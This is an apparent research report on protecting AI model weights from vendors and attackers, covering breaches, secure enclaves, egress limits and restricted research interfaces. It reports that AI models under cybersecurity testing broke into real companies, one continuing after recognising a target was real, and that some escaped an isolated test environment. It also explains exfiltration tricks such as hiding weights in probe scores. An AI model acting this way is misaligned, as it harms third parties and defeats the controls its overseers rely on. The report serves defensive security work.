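Fireworks AI runs open models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials, though it has not said how the attacker got them. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reconstructs the events from the companies' notices. The attacker reached the settings for customers' evaluation jobs, where customers had stored keys to other services. At first Fireworks had no evidence that the attacker had reached customers' models or datasets. On 9 November, after bringing in outside investigators, it reported that the attacker had also reached datasets and incomplete model weights for a limited set of accounts.

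Part of the damage came through one of Fireworks' own suppliers, a cloud company that hosted its research machines. Someone attacked that company on 23 October and the next day used it to reach the machines and run an unauthorised program, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Fireworks found no effect on its service for running models or its training software, and it does not store payment card numbers, according to *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Because Fireworks specialises in open models, the incomplete weights were probably customers' own versions of them.

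Three customers traced incidents of their own to Fireworks, although none of their statements confirms that a single intrusion caused all three:

- **Uber** had built a cloud storage environment for the vendor. On 7 October, a day after Fireworks discovered the misuse, someone used the vendor's valid credentials to read drivers' licence details there. State filings count nearly 7,900 affected drivers, according to Stan (2026), in *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI*, but Uber has not given a total.
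- **Cursor**, which makes a programming tool, had given Fireworks a key to stored records of its coding agents' work. Some records contained credentials that nobody had removed. These led to a tampered version of an extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which Cursor's marketplace distributed for about 11 hours on 29 October.
- **Notion**, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to classify conversations with its AI. The attackers accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1 per cent of its customers' workspaces, and most of these could not be linked to anyone, according to Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*.

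Uber's arrangement resembles one a laboratory might make for a tooling vendor, with a separate storage area that the vendor can read. Uber's alerts did not go off, and an intruder with valid credentials can look like the vendor doing its job. If the vendor routinely read terabytes of activations, such an intruder would be even harder to detect.

At Cursor, permission to read old records also made it possible to change software that programmers install, because the records contained credentials. A laboratory's logs of a vendor's experiments could contain similar credentials, so the laboratory needs to search the logs for them before it can safely grant read access.

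Uber cut its connections on 9 October, when it heard from the vendor, but the intruder had read the data two days earlier. Notion did not hear until 2 November, almost four weeks after Fireworks discovered the first breach. A laboratory that relies on its vendor's warning to revoke access may act too late, so it should set credentials to expire after hours or days and be able to cancel them all at once.

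Fireworks attributes the attacks to a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models, a practice known as LLMjacking. Greig reports that Google's security researchers have seen victims face more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day, and up to $1 million before anyone revoked the access. These criminals want to use models at someone else's expense and do not need the weights. But a vendor's credentials for a closed model would be worth stealing for the same reason, and whoever bought them could use them for other purposes, such as stealing the weights.

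### The shared test environment at Irregular

Irregular, an Israeli company, tests how well AI models can hack computer systems. In the incidents that became public in summer 2026, models it was testing broke into other organisations through the test environment's internet connection, which Irregular's customers did not know about. Nobody broke into Irregular itself in these incidents.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model attacks machines on a simulated network to find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompt told Claude it had no internet access. Because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular, the machines were connected. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude had broken into real systems. Three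 organisations were victims:

- In four runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company, extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning recognised that the system was real, but it continued.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner. The model used credentials from the scanner to enter more of that company's systems.
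- In another run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had exploited a real website with the same name as Irregular's fictional target, then found and used credentials for that site. Two days later, *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) reported a similar incident at Meta. In September, Google became the fourth developer to disclose such an incident when it confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reported that Gemini retrieved no information from them.

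None of the laboratories has reported losing weights. Anthropic ran its tests on infrastructure that had no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports no evidence that anyone breached its customers' systems or leaked their data. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, says this is probably true but could mislead readers, because the organisations the models attacked were not Irregular's customers.

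Nobody confirmed before the tests that the machines were offline or noticed the attacks while they were happening. The earliest attacks date from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when another company's incident prompted it to search its records. Irregular points out that customers usually want results within 48 to 72 hours, that the attacks came late in very long runs, and that the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity anyway. These difficulties are real, but monitoring such tests is a large part of what Irregular's customers pay for. At about the same time, models went beyond the limits of a UK AI Security Institute test in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. The institute detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began and contained the activity within about an hour.

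Irregular also maintains that all the disclosures concern one issue from a single test scenario. Anthropic describes three different scenarios, and Woodward objected that incidents with the same cause are still separate incidents. In August, Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected, according to Martin (2026) in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. The company has not published a total.

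In a separate incident in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The incident, which OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July, led Anthropic to review its own tests. Checking the network settings would have prevented the Irregular incidents, where the connection was already open, but not the escape at OpenAI, where the models got through a barrier that was in place.

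The Irregular incidents show how a tooling vendor could fail to isolate its machines from the internet. Anthropic wrongly believed for months that its models were running on isolated machines. Had those machines also held the weights, the same mistake would have given a thief or a compromised tool a way to send them out. Before putting any weights in a vendor's environment, a laboratory should therefore try to connect to the internet from inside it and confirm that the attempt fails, then repeat the test whenever someone changes the set-up. Debugging products that use AI agents need particular care, because an agent could find an open connection even with no human attacker involved.

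### How the risks add up

Each additional vendor that can reach the weights gives an attacker another chance. Suppose that the chance of a breach in a given year is 2 per cent at the laboratory and 5 per cent at each of three vendors. These figures are invented, because nobody has published reliable ones. If the breaches are independent, the chance that the laboratory and all three vendors get through the year safely is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 84 per cent. The chance of at least one breach is

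1 − 0.98 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.16, or 16 per cent.

| Who can reach the weights | Chance of at least one breach in a year |
|---|---|
| Laboratory only | 2.0% |
| Laboratory and one vendor | 6.9% |
| Laboratory and two vendors | 11.6% |
| Laboratory and three vendors | 16.0% |
| Three vendors, with the laboratory's own risk halved | 15.1% |
| Three vendors, with each vendor's risk halved | 9.2% |

In this example, the laboratory gains little by improving its own security, because most of the risk lies with the vendors. Dropping one vendor would reduce the total risk more than halving the laboratory's own risk would. Over five years, the chance of at least one breach is about 58 per cent with three vendors and 10 per cent with none.

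Only vendors that could expose the weights belong in this calculation. The people who used Mythos got answers from the model, so that vendor environment would not count towards the risk of weight theft unless it could also be used to reach the weight files. A laboratory can therefore lower the total risk by restricting what a vendor can reach, without dropping the vendor.

The assumption of independence is unrealistic, because all three vendors may fail together if they install the same compromised package. If they always failed together, they would add only as much risk as one vendor, and the laboratory's total would fall to 6.9 per cent. If the 5 per cent estimate for each vendor is right, the true figure would lie between 6.9 and 16 per cent.

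When laboratories share a vendor, simultaneous breaches across the industry become much more likely. Suppose that four laboratories each use a different vendor, and each vendor has a 5 per cent yearly risk of a breach. The chance that at least one laboratory is exposed in a given year is 18.5 per cent, and the chance that all four are exposed is 1 in 160,000. If they share one vendor with the same risk, both chances are 5 per cent. The average number of laboratories exposed is the same, but a single breach could now affect all four. A vendor that holds four laboratories' secrets is also a more attractive target, so its own risk may be higher than 5 per cent.

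Irregular's four customers had this kind of exposure. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the incidents were mostly one problem at one supplier, although people had read them as four laboratories independently losing control of their models. But sharing a vendor also helped OpenAI, which might otherwise have learned of its own incident much later. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July what it had found, and Irregular alerted OpenAI two days later.

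Laboratories can't easily spread their work over more vendors, because few organisations can do it. 凤凰网's *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？* (2026) reports that Sundeep Bhimireddy, who runs the software start-up Von AI, told CNBC that Irregular was one of a small number of organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, with the skills for advanced security testing. Interpretability has a similar problem, as Anthropic is an investor in Goodfire, which is also working inside OpenAI.

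### Whether small vendors can match a laboratory

A team that watches for intruders day and night needs roughly ten people, whether the company has 50 employees or 5,000, so strong security takes up a larger share of a small vendor's budget. Irregular had raised $80 million by August 2026, which is large for a start-up but small compared with a frontier laboratory's budget.

A well-funded vendor can still be breached. Fireworks had 304 employees and $1.8 billion in funding, according to Bordeaux (2026), and a criminal group still got in. The breach gives a laboratory good reason to doubt that Fireworks had reached SL3, but it doesn't prove that Fireworks fell short, since even SL3 doesn't guarantee protection against every criminal attack.

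Laboratories make security mistakes too. Fortune first learned that Mythos existed because Anthropic had left details of it in a publicly accessible database. A small vendor may have an advantage against some insiders, because ten engineers who know each other are easier to supervise than thousands of employees. Against a capable state, a small vendor seems unlikely to match the security of a laboratory that is still struggling to reach SL4 or SL5. But it only needs to do so if it holds the weights or credentials that give access to them.

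Laboratories often judge a vendor's security partly by a SOC 2 Type II audit, such as the one Goodfire passed. Auditors might check whether the company closed the accounts of a sample of former employees on time, and whether staff need a second proof of identity to log in. A clean report is therefore reasonable evidence that a vendor handles such routine matters well.

An audit of this kind is less informative about the other routes. It would be unlikely to identify an engineer whom a foreign government has recruited, because that person's account and permissions would be in order. It would not normally test whether a particular experiment is offline, so a company could pass and still make Irregular's mistake. The audit also covers only a past period and the systems that the company included. The report can leave out suppliers such as the cloud company through which intruders reached Fireworks'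 research machines.

Goodfire also offers a public summary, the SOC 3 report, but such summaries omit the auditors' detailed tests and results. A laboratory should ask for the full SOC 2 report, which Goodfire provides on request. It can then check whether the audit covered the systems that would handle its model, which suppliers the audit excluded, and which controls Goodfire expects customers to operate themselves. If the vendor will have access to the weights, the laboratory should also hire specialists to try to break into the vendor's systems, since that tests the defences directly.

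## Keeping the weights inside secure enclaves

A vendor's own security matters much less if nobody at the vendor can read the weights, even while the vendor's tool is working on them. Secure enclaves, which are hardware-protected areas of a processor that the machine's operator cannot read, are meant to make this possible. The large cloud companies already rent them out. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. The group ranked confidential computing (running software in such enclaves) fourth in importance.

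### How a vendor's job would run

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how two organisations that don't trust each other can both rely on the same enclave. A vendor's job on a closed model would take six steps:

1. When the manufacturer makes the chip, it burns in secret numbers, from which the chip derives a private signing key. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
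2. The enclave starts and loads its operating system, the laboratory's inference code and the vendor's tool. Each layer of software records a hash of the next one before starting it. The enclave also creates a temporary pair of encryption keys.
3. The laboratory sends the enclave a random number. The chip signs a report containing the hashes, the temporary public key and the random number, which proves that the report is new. This signed proof is called attestation.
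4. The laboratory compares the hashes with the ones it expects. If they all match, it encrypts the decryption key for the weights so that only this enclave can read it, and sends it.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights and runs the tool. The chip encrypts everything the enclave writes to main memory.
6. The enclave sends the approved results to the agreed recipients and shuts down. The chip then destroys the memory key, which makes any leftover data unreadable.

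The laboratory also has to know which software each hash stands for, and it can check this if the builds are reproducible. The processor's microcode is closed, so users have to trust Intel or AMD for that layer. The software must also block remote logins, or an administrator could change it after the chip had signed the report. Trask and colleagues argue that if all this holds, the machine's operator could read the data only by colluding with the chip's manufacturer.

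Attestation proves which code is running, but not that the code is safe. The infected Orion updates, for example, would have passed attestation. The laboratory therefore still has to review the vendor's tool, even though it may contain methods the vendor wants to keep secret.

### Hiding the tool from the laboratory

Trask and colleagues propose a way for a laboratory to check a vendor's tool without reading all of its code. AI programs consist largely of calls to standard operations in open-source libraries such as PyTorch. The vendor blacks out the secret parts of its code, and a checking program confirms that those parts call only operations on an agreed list. The list might include adding and multiplying tables of numbers, but not opening a network connection. The laboratory can hide parts of its inference code in the same way. Each side can give the other a mock version of its model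 or tool to test against, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved the code.

The list stops hidden code from sending data out directly, but the vendor still receives the tool's results. A malicious tool could hide weights in them, for instance in the last digits of each probe score, so the laboratory also needs to limit the size of the results. If each run may return 2 megabytes, the tool would need at least 500,000 runs to extract a 1-terabyte model.

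### Two trials with outside assessors

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for this kind of collaboration, ran a pilot in 2024 with Anthropic and what is now the UK AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe it in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The pilot used nothing secret, with the small open model GPT-2 standing in for Anthropic's models and five rows of a biology dataset for the institute's questions. The enclave combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor used to run large models. Agreeing on the calculation and running it took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call, and only 71 seconds of that went on moving the files, computing and returning the results. The outside researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a closed laboratory would want to hide.

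In August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the first trial with real secrets. Google took part with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are closed. AVERI, a non-profit that assesses AI systems, tested the model with unpublished prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the assessors could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

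In practice, the assessors had to trust Google more than the method intends. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that some of Google's code used proprietary operations that nobody could fully inspect or check against a list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not reproduce every build. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, and the enclave ran on Google's own cloud. The trial is therefore better evidence that outsiders can test a model without receiving its weights than that they can keep their own methods secret from the laboratory.

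Both trials involved sending prompts to a model and collecting its answers. Neither tested a tool that reads activations or changes weights, so they provide little direct evidence about debugging. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations.

### What enclaves cost in speed

Trask and colleagues put the slowdown on an H100 at less than 5 per cent, but they took the figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article and did not measure it themselves. Gekker and colleagues say performance still needs to be tested across different models and hardware.

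Interpretability tools could slow an enclave down more than ordinary use does, because the hardware has to encrypt whatever passes between the graphics processor and main memory. Ordinary use sends little more than text. A model with 100 layers, each 10,000 numbers wide, produces 2 megabytes of activations per token at two bytes per number. Recording every layer at the 14,000 tokens a second that Goodfire reached on one machine would send 28 gigabytes each second. Recording one layer would send 280 megabytes.

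Large models also need many processors. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, but a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 H100s. The laboratory would have to encrypt the links between them, and the timing of their messages could still reveal something about the model's design.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), published before the Gemini trial, judged that enclave evaluations needed to become significantly more efficient to suit frontier models. Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing speed. Nobody has yet shown this for a model spread over dozens of processors, though it may be true for a model on one.

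### Attacks by someone who can open the machine

In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on recent Intel and AMD server enclaves. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that a hobbyist could build the equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. The device fits between a memory module and its socket and records the encrypted data passing through. The attacker must also control the core of the operating system (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025), but whoever runs the machine usually already does.

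The attack exploits deterministic encryption, in which the same data written to the same address always looks the same when encrypted. When the chip signs something, it splits a secret number into short pieces and uses each piece to look up an entry in a table. The researchers worked out what each entry looked like when encrypted and watched which entries the chip fetched. If the entries are numbered 0 to 3 and the chip fetches entries 2, 0 and 3, those are the pieces of the secret number.

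Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel attestation key in this way from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. With the key, they could forge a signed report that an ordinary computer was a genuine enclave. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from a different computer while running their own work unprotected. A laboratory deceived like this would send its decryption key to a machine whose owner could copy the weights.

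The manufacturers don't promise to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that these attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has also indicated it cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update.

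How well an enclave protects the weights therefore depends heavily on where the machine is. The vendor's own engineers could carry out the attack on a machine in the vendor's office, but to attack one in the laboratory's data centre they would first have to get into the building and open the machine. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting attestation only from particular processors known to be in secure places, which is easy for a laboratory that owns the machines. But the vendor then has to trust the laboratory, whose staff could use the same attack to read the vendor's tool.

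### Attacks through software and side channels

A 2026 attack on AMD's enclaves, called Fabricked, needs no physical access. Tom's Hardware reports that a malicious cloud operator can interfere with how the processor routes memory during startup, then read and change the protected memory and forge attestation reports. The attack worked every time. An intruder who gained the operator's privileges could presumably do the same, so an enclave does not make up for a badly defended host.

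Other attacks use side channels, which reveal data indirectly through timing, patterns of memory use or electromagnetic signals. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory. *Kraken* (2026) describes extracting weights from a graphics processor's electromagnetic signals at close range, with an exploratory test on a language model from further away. Chipmakers leave much of this problem to their customers. AMD's *TDXRay* responds to researchers who traced memory use in Intel's enclaves. It treats the techniques as known and out of scope, and advises developers to follow existing practices, such as writing code whose timing does not depend on secret data.

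Many side channels are too slow to leak a whole model. *PAGE404* (2026) reports that one customer on a shared NVIDIA GH200 could identify another's type of work with about 90 per cent accuracy, and estimate the number of tokens processed to within about five. Two cooperating programs could also use this side channel to pass 8,100 bits a second. At that speed a 1-terabyte model would take about 31 years to leak, but a 256-bit decryption key would take a thirtieth of a second. A laboratory can avoid this attack by not sharing the processor with other customers while a vendor's tool is running.

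### Weight enclaves in the draft SL5 standard

A laboratory can also isolate the whole network on which the weights are stored and used. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from frontier laboratories, published a preliminary standard for this in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is meant to help laboratories become able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on an operation with a budget of up to $1 billion.

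The draft describes a research network with no connection to the outside world. This network contains more tightly isolated networks, called weight enclaves, which hold the most sensitive models and every system that uses their weights directly. The draft explicitly places interpretability there, alongside training, fine-tuning and ordinary use of the model. Each weight enclave must be in a single facility. Its AI processors would need their own attestation and protected memory, so the design supplements secure enclaves.

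Only code that the laboratory has tested and signed may run in a weight enclave. The draft bans interactive coding environments, in which a researcher types a command, looks at the result and tries something else. Much interpretability research works this way. An agent such as the one in Goodfire's Silico, which plans and runs one experiment after another, could not run new code inside the enclave until the laboratory had tested and signed it. The draft lets AI models run their own research experiments in the wider network, but without direct access to the protected weights.

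To save time, the laboratory could sign one flexible tool and let the vendor change its settings. The risk is a composition attack, in which someone extracts data by combining operations that are each permitted. The 2 × 2 layer used earlier to show how activations reveal weights had the rows (2, 1) and (−1, 3). A vendor might reasonably have permission to set a layer's input and to export its output. If it sets the input to (1, 0), the output is (2, −1), which is the first column of the weight matrix. An input of (0, 1) gives the second column, (1, 3), so the vendor has the whole layer after two permitted requests.

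Thiergart and colleagues suggest two remedies. The processor could accept only approved sequences of operations, for example by allowing an export only after an averaging step. Alternatively, developers could merge several operations into one verified program that never exposes the intermediate values. Current commercial hardware has no mechanism against composition attacks, and in their draft the researchers leave open whether either remedy is feasible for interpretability.

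NVIDIA's Blackwell processors also rely for part of their protection on an enclave in the machine's main processor, the kind that TEE.fail broke. The draft calls for AI processors that can shut out the rest of the machine by themselves and resist physical tampering. It also requires shielded racks, which would help against attacks like Kraken. Chipmakers need years to add such features, so laboratories have to ask for them well in advance.

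### Egress limits and the volume of activations

Each weight enclave's hardware also limits how fast data can leave. This limit holds even if an attacker has got past every other defence, and larger transfers have to be made on encrypted disks. The draft does not specify a speed, which would depend on the size of the model and the expected attackers.

In 2025, Anthropic introduced egress limits, which restrict the flow of data out of its systems, as part of the ASL-3 security standard it applies to models above a certain level of risk. It called these controls preliminary and expected to lower the limits until an attacker would have little chance of removing a model undetected. It thought it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection. Setting the limits had already required the company to learn what data was leaving its systems.

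ASL-3 was not designed to stop insiders who have access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. This exclusion refers to employees, but a vendor's engineer working on the same systems would pose much the same risk.

An egress limit works only if the model is much larger than anything that needs to leave, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. Raw activations can easily be too large. In the 100-layer example, at 2 megabytes a token, half a million tokens produce 1 terabyte of activations, as much data as a trillion-weight model at one byte per weight. A limit of 1 megabit a second would let out one token's activations every 16 seconds.

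The analysis therefore has to happen inside, and only summaries can leave. The table shows how much difference this makes for a million tokens.

| What leaves the enclave | Size | Time at 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from all 100 layers | 2 TB | 185 days |
| Activations from one layer | 20 GB | 44 hours |
| The 50 most active features per token, at one layer | 300 MB | 40 minutes |
| One probe score per token | 2 MB | 16 seconds |

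The row for features allows six bytes to record each feature's number and strength. A vendor could also export a trained autoencoder. One with 100,000 features would have about 2 billion parameters and take up 4 gigabytes. Sending it would take about nine hours, regardless of how many tokens the vendor had used to train it.

Working this way requires the laboratory to supply the storage and computing power for all the activations that the vendor collects. A researcher who sees something odd in a summary cannot look through the raw data at the office, and may have to wait for the laboratory to approve a new program. These limits would hinder exploratory research most and would matter little to a vendor that knows what it is looking for, such as one running an existing probe.

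Summaries can also reveal more than the laboratory intends. Suppose a vendor is allowed to request the average activation over any group of tokens. If the average over ten tokens is 2.0, and the average over nine of them is 1.5, the activation for the remaining token is 10 × 2.0 − 9 × 1.5 = 6.5. The vendor could repeat this to recover more individual activations, and with enough of them it could start solving for weights. The laboratory could prevent this by fixing the groups in advance or refusing requests that overlap too much.

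### Secure weight modules

Gekker and colleagues also describe a secure weight module, a device that does not exist yet but would store the weights and run the model inside a tamper-resistant case. A secure enclave depends on dozens of hardware and software components, any of which could expose the weights if an attacker compromised it. The module would have no operating system and would offer only a small set of operations built into the hardware. In one proposed design, the weights go into memory that the device can write only once, and fixed connections keep them out of the area that handles inputs and outputs.

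Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming for a slowdown of less than 10 per cent. They expect a complete module to be several years from production, and cite estimates of 18 months to four years for developing tamper resistance against the most capable states. Even a perfect module could not stop someone from distilling the model from its answers, so they also suggest limiting what the module returns, for instance to the few most likely tokens.

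Such a device would suit ordinary use of a model much better than debugging. Reading activations, steering and computing gradients all require operations that its designers would prefer to leave out, and each added operation would make the device harder to verify. A laboratory could keep the version that serves customers in these devices and let vendors study a copy in a weight enclave, but that copy would be easier to steal.

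### Computing on encrypted data

Cryptography could in principle protect the weights without trusted hardware. With homomorphic encryption, the laboratory would encrypt the weights, the vendor would compute on the encrypted weights, and only the laboratory could decrypt the result. Secure multi-party computation instead splits each number into shares that reveal nothing on their own. To share 7, one party might hold 12 and the other −5. The parties can add shared numbers without communicating, but they must exchange messages to multiply them, and a large language model performs billions of multiplications for every token.

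Neither method is practical for a whole frontier model. Homomorphic encryption typically makes a calculation at least thousands of times slower, while an enclave slows it by a few per cent. Nonlinear functions are particularly slow to compute under encryption, so some faster systems leave them unencrypted. Li and colleagues exploited this to steal the weights of GPT-2.

A single probe is a more realistic use, because computing w·h at one layer of the example model takes only 10,000 multiplications. The vendor could encrypt the probe's numbers w and send them to the laboratory, which would combine them with its own activations h and return an encrypted score. The vendor would keep its probe secret and never receive the activations. It could still cheat by sending a w with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, since the score would then reveal one activation exactly. The laboratory would therefore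 have to limit the number of probes, as it would other requests.

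## Letting vendors work through a restricted interface

A laboratory can also protect the weights by running the model on its own servers and letting a vendor send only certain kinds of request. This needs no special hardware, and laboratories already sell ordinary access to their models in much the same way. But a tooling vendor wants some information that such an interface normally hides, so the laboratory has to decide which requests to accept and how much to send back.

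### From structured access to a research interface

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named this approach "structured access". A developer lets people use its AI system under controls designed to prevent harmful use and to stop users from modifying or copying the system to escape those controls. An early example was GPT-3, which approved customers could use through OpenAI's interface without receiving the model. Shevlane pointed out that a weight file is both information that people can copy and share and a tool that they can use remotely. A developer that provides only remote use can withdraw it later.

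Releasing most of the information and holding back one piece works badly. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users couldn't use the model without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it without restriction.

An interpretability vendor is a difficult case for structured access because it wants to learn about the model more than to use it. Shevlane thought that academics could still run interpretability tests through structured access and learn in general terms how a private model works. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, from the research institute Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), suggested giving researchers special logins with deeper access than commercial customers get.

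Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, analysed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what researchers would need from a restricted interface. Of the 25 interpretability papers, 14 studied models that the researchers' own organisations had built, 9 studied open models, and 2 combined several kinds of access. None relied on an interface alone. One interviewee said that interpretability required "full code access to the model in some complicated way". Another thought researchers could map where a model processes a piece of information without seeing the actual numbers. A third replied that even this would reveal much about the architecture, such as the number and size of the model's components.

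Bucknall and Trager recommended that laboratories build research interfaces offering output scores, fine-tuning, families of related models, and versions that stay available after newer ones appear. Stable versions would matter to vendors too, since a probe fitted to one checkpoint may fail on the next. But they left out reading and changing a model's internals, because the internals were sensitive and the methods for working with them were immature. They also warned that someone with comprehensive access to activations could infer the approximate weights. The methods have matured since 2023, as Goodfire's work for OpenAI suggests, but activations are still as sensitive.

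### How a remote interpretability request runs

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service funded by the US National Science Foundation and developed at Northeastern University, already offers remote access to the internals of open models. Researchers use it through a programming library called nnsight. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, illustrate the method with a small experiment on Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model the words "The truth is the" and set three neurons in one layer to 10, which made it continue with a word such as "lie" instead of "truth". A request like this takes five steps:

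1. The researcher writes a few lines of code that name the layer, the change and the values to keep. The library records these instructions as an intervention graph, which lists the operations and the points where they connect to the model.
2. The researcher's computer saves the graph as a text file and sends it to NDIF.
3. NDIF passes the graph to the machines that already hold the model. If the model is spread over several machines, each one receives the whole graph but holds only part of the weights.
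4. The server runs the model on the prompt. At each layer named in the graph, it carries out the researcher's operations and feeds any altered values back into the calculation.
5. The server returns only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

The server can also do the analysis and return a single score. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals, an older system that sends activations to the user's computer and back for every change. NDIF was much faster on experiments that changed activations because it kept them on the server. Keeping them there would also help a laboratory stay within an egress limit.

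The current version of nnsight, released on 23 November 2026, lets users write ordinary Python that reads, edits or saves any layer's output, attention pattern or gradient. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists models up to the size of Llama-3.1-405B, and NDIF offers to load others, including training checkpoints, on demand. Access is free for researchers and teachers who have a US affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Other programmers have built on the service, including with the library described in lmprobe's *Remote Execution*. A user supplies two lists of prompts and fits a probe to the middle layers of a 70-billion-weight Llama model, though the library's remote functions are not yet fully tested.

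NDIF offers no closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think companies could adopt the design for theirs, but its present safeguards mainly stop users from interfering with one another. For example, users work with a copy of the model's parameters, which protects the original from tampering but would not keep a closed model's weights secret. The library also downloads the model's structure without its weights, so a company that used it unchanged for a closed model would reveal the architecture. The company could avoid this by offering only a few numbered access points.

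### Tinker, a similar interface for training

Tinker, which Thinking Machines launched in 2025, applies a similar idea to training. The user writes the training algorithm on their own computer and calls a few fixed functions on the company's servers for tasks such as computing gradients for a batch of examples, updating the weights or generating text. Tinker trains a LoRA, a small set of additional weights, and leaves the main model unchanged. Like NDIF, it serves open models, but a laboratory could build the same kind of interface for a closed one.

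A Tinker user can invent a new training method without running any code on the machine that holds the weights. Earlier commercial services let users supply training data but not the training algorithm. A vendor could use an interface like Tinker's to test a repair, which the laboratory could then discard or apply to the model. The vendor could also misuse the interface, for instance by submitting examples that look harmless but together teach the model harmful behaviour. It is unclear whether a laboratory could reliably detect this.

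### One deception probe, three designs

How much a vendor learns through an interface depends heavily on what the server returns. Suppose a vendor wants to train a probe to detect deception. It has 2,000 of the model's answers, half honest and half deceptive, each 500 tokens long, and another 1,000 answers for testing. The laboratory lets it use one middle layer, which produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token.

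If the server returns the raw activations, the vendor downloads 20 gigabytes for the million tokens in the training answers. The vendor can then fit any kind of probe, study the answers the probe gets wrong, and reuse the data for other projects. It might discover, for example, that the deceptive answers form two clusters, one of lies and the other of role-play. The vendor also learns the layer's width and gets data that would help it train an imitation of the model. Activations from a single middle layer are not enough to solve for the weights directly, but the risk grows with each extra layer. If the server averages the activations over each answer first, the download shrinks to 40 megabytes, but the vendor can no longer find the sentence where a lie begins.

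The risk also depends on which layers the vendor can read. In most current models, the residual stream starts as each token's entry in the embedding table, which is part of the weights. A vendor allowed to read it at that point could copy the whole table by sending every token in the vocabulary once.

**Training the probe on the server and returning its weights.** The vendor now receives 10,001 numbers, or about 20 kilobytes. Bucknall and Trager noted that someone can train a probe on activations without seeing their values, and a request to NDIF can already include a training loop. The vendor can use the probe's weights as a steering direction or compare them with other probes' weights. But it can't see the two clusters, and it can only train the kinds of probe the interface supports.

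A probe's weights can still reveal individual activations if the vendor chooses the training examples dishonestly. In a simple probe, the weights are the average activation of the deceptive answers minus the average of the honest ones. If the vendor submits only one answer of each kind, with two-dimensional activations (3, 1) and (1, 2), the server returns their exact difference, (2, −1). By repeating this with the same honest answer, the vendor could recover the activation of every other answer, offset by the same unknown amount. The laboratory therefore has to require a minimum number of examples and refuse nearly identical training sets.

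The server can train the probe, test it on the other 1,000 answers and return only an accuracy score, such as 94 per cent. The score has 1,001 possible values, so it contains less than 10 bits of information. The vendor would need more than 16,000 scores to receive as much data as a single set of probe weights contains.

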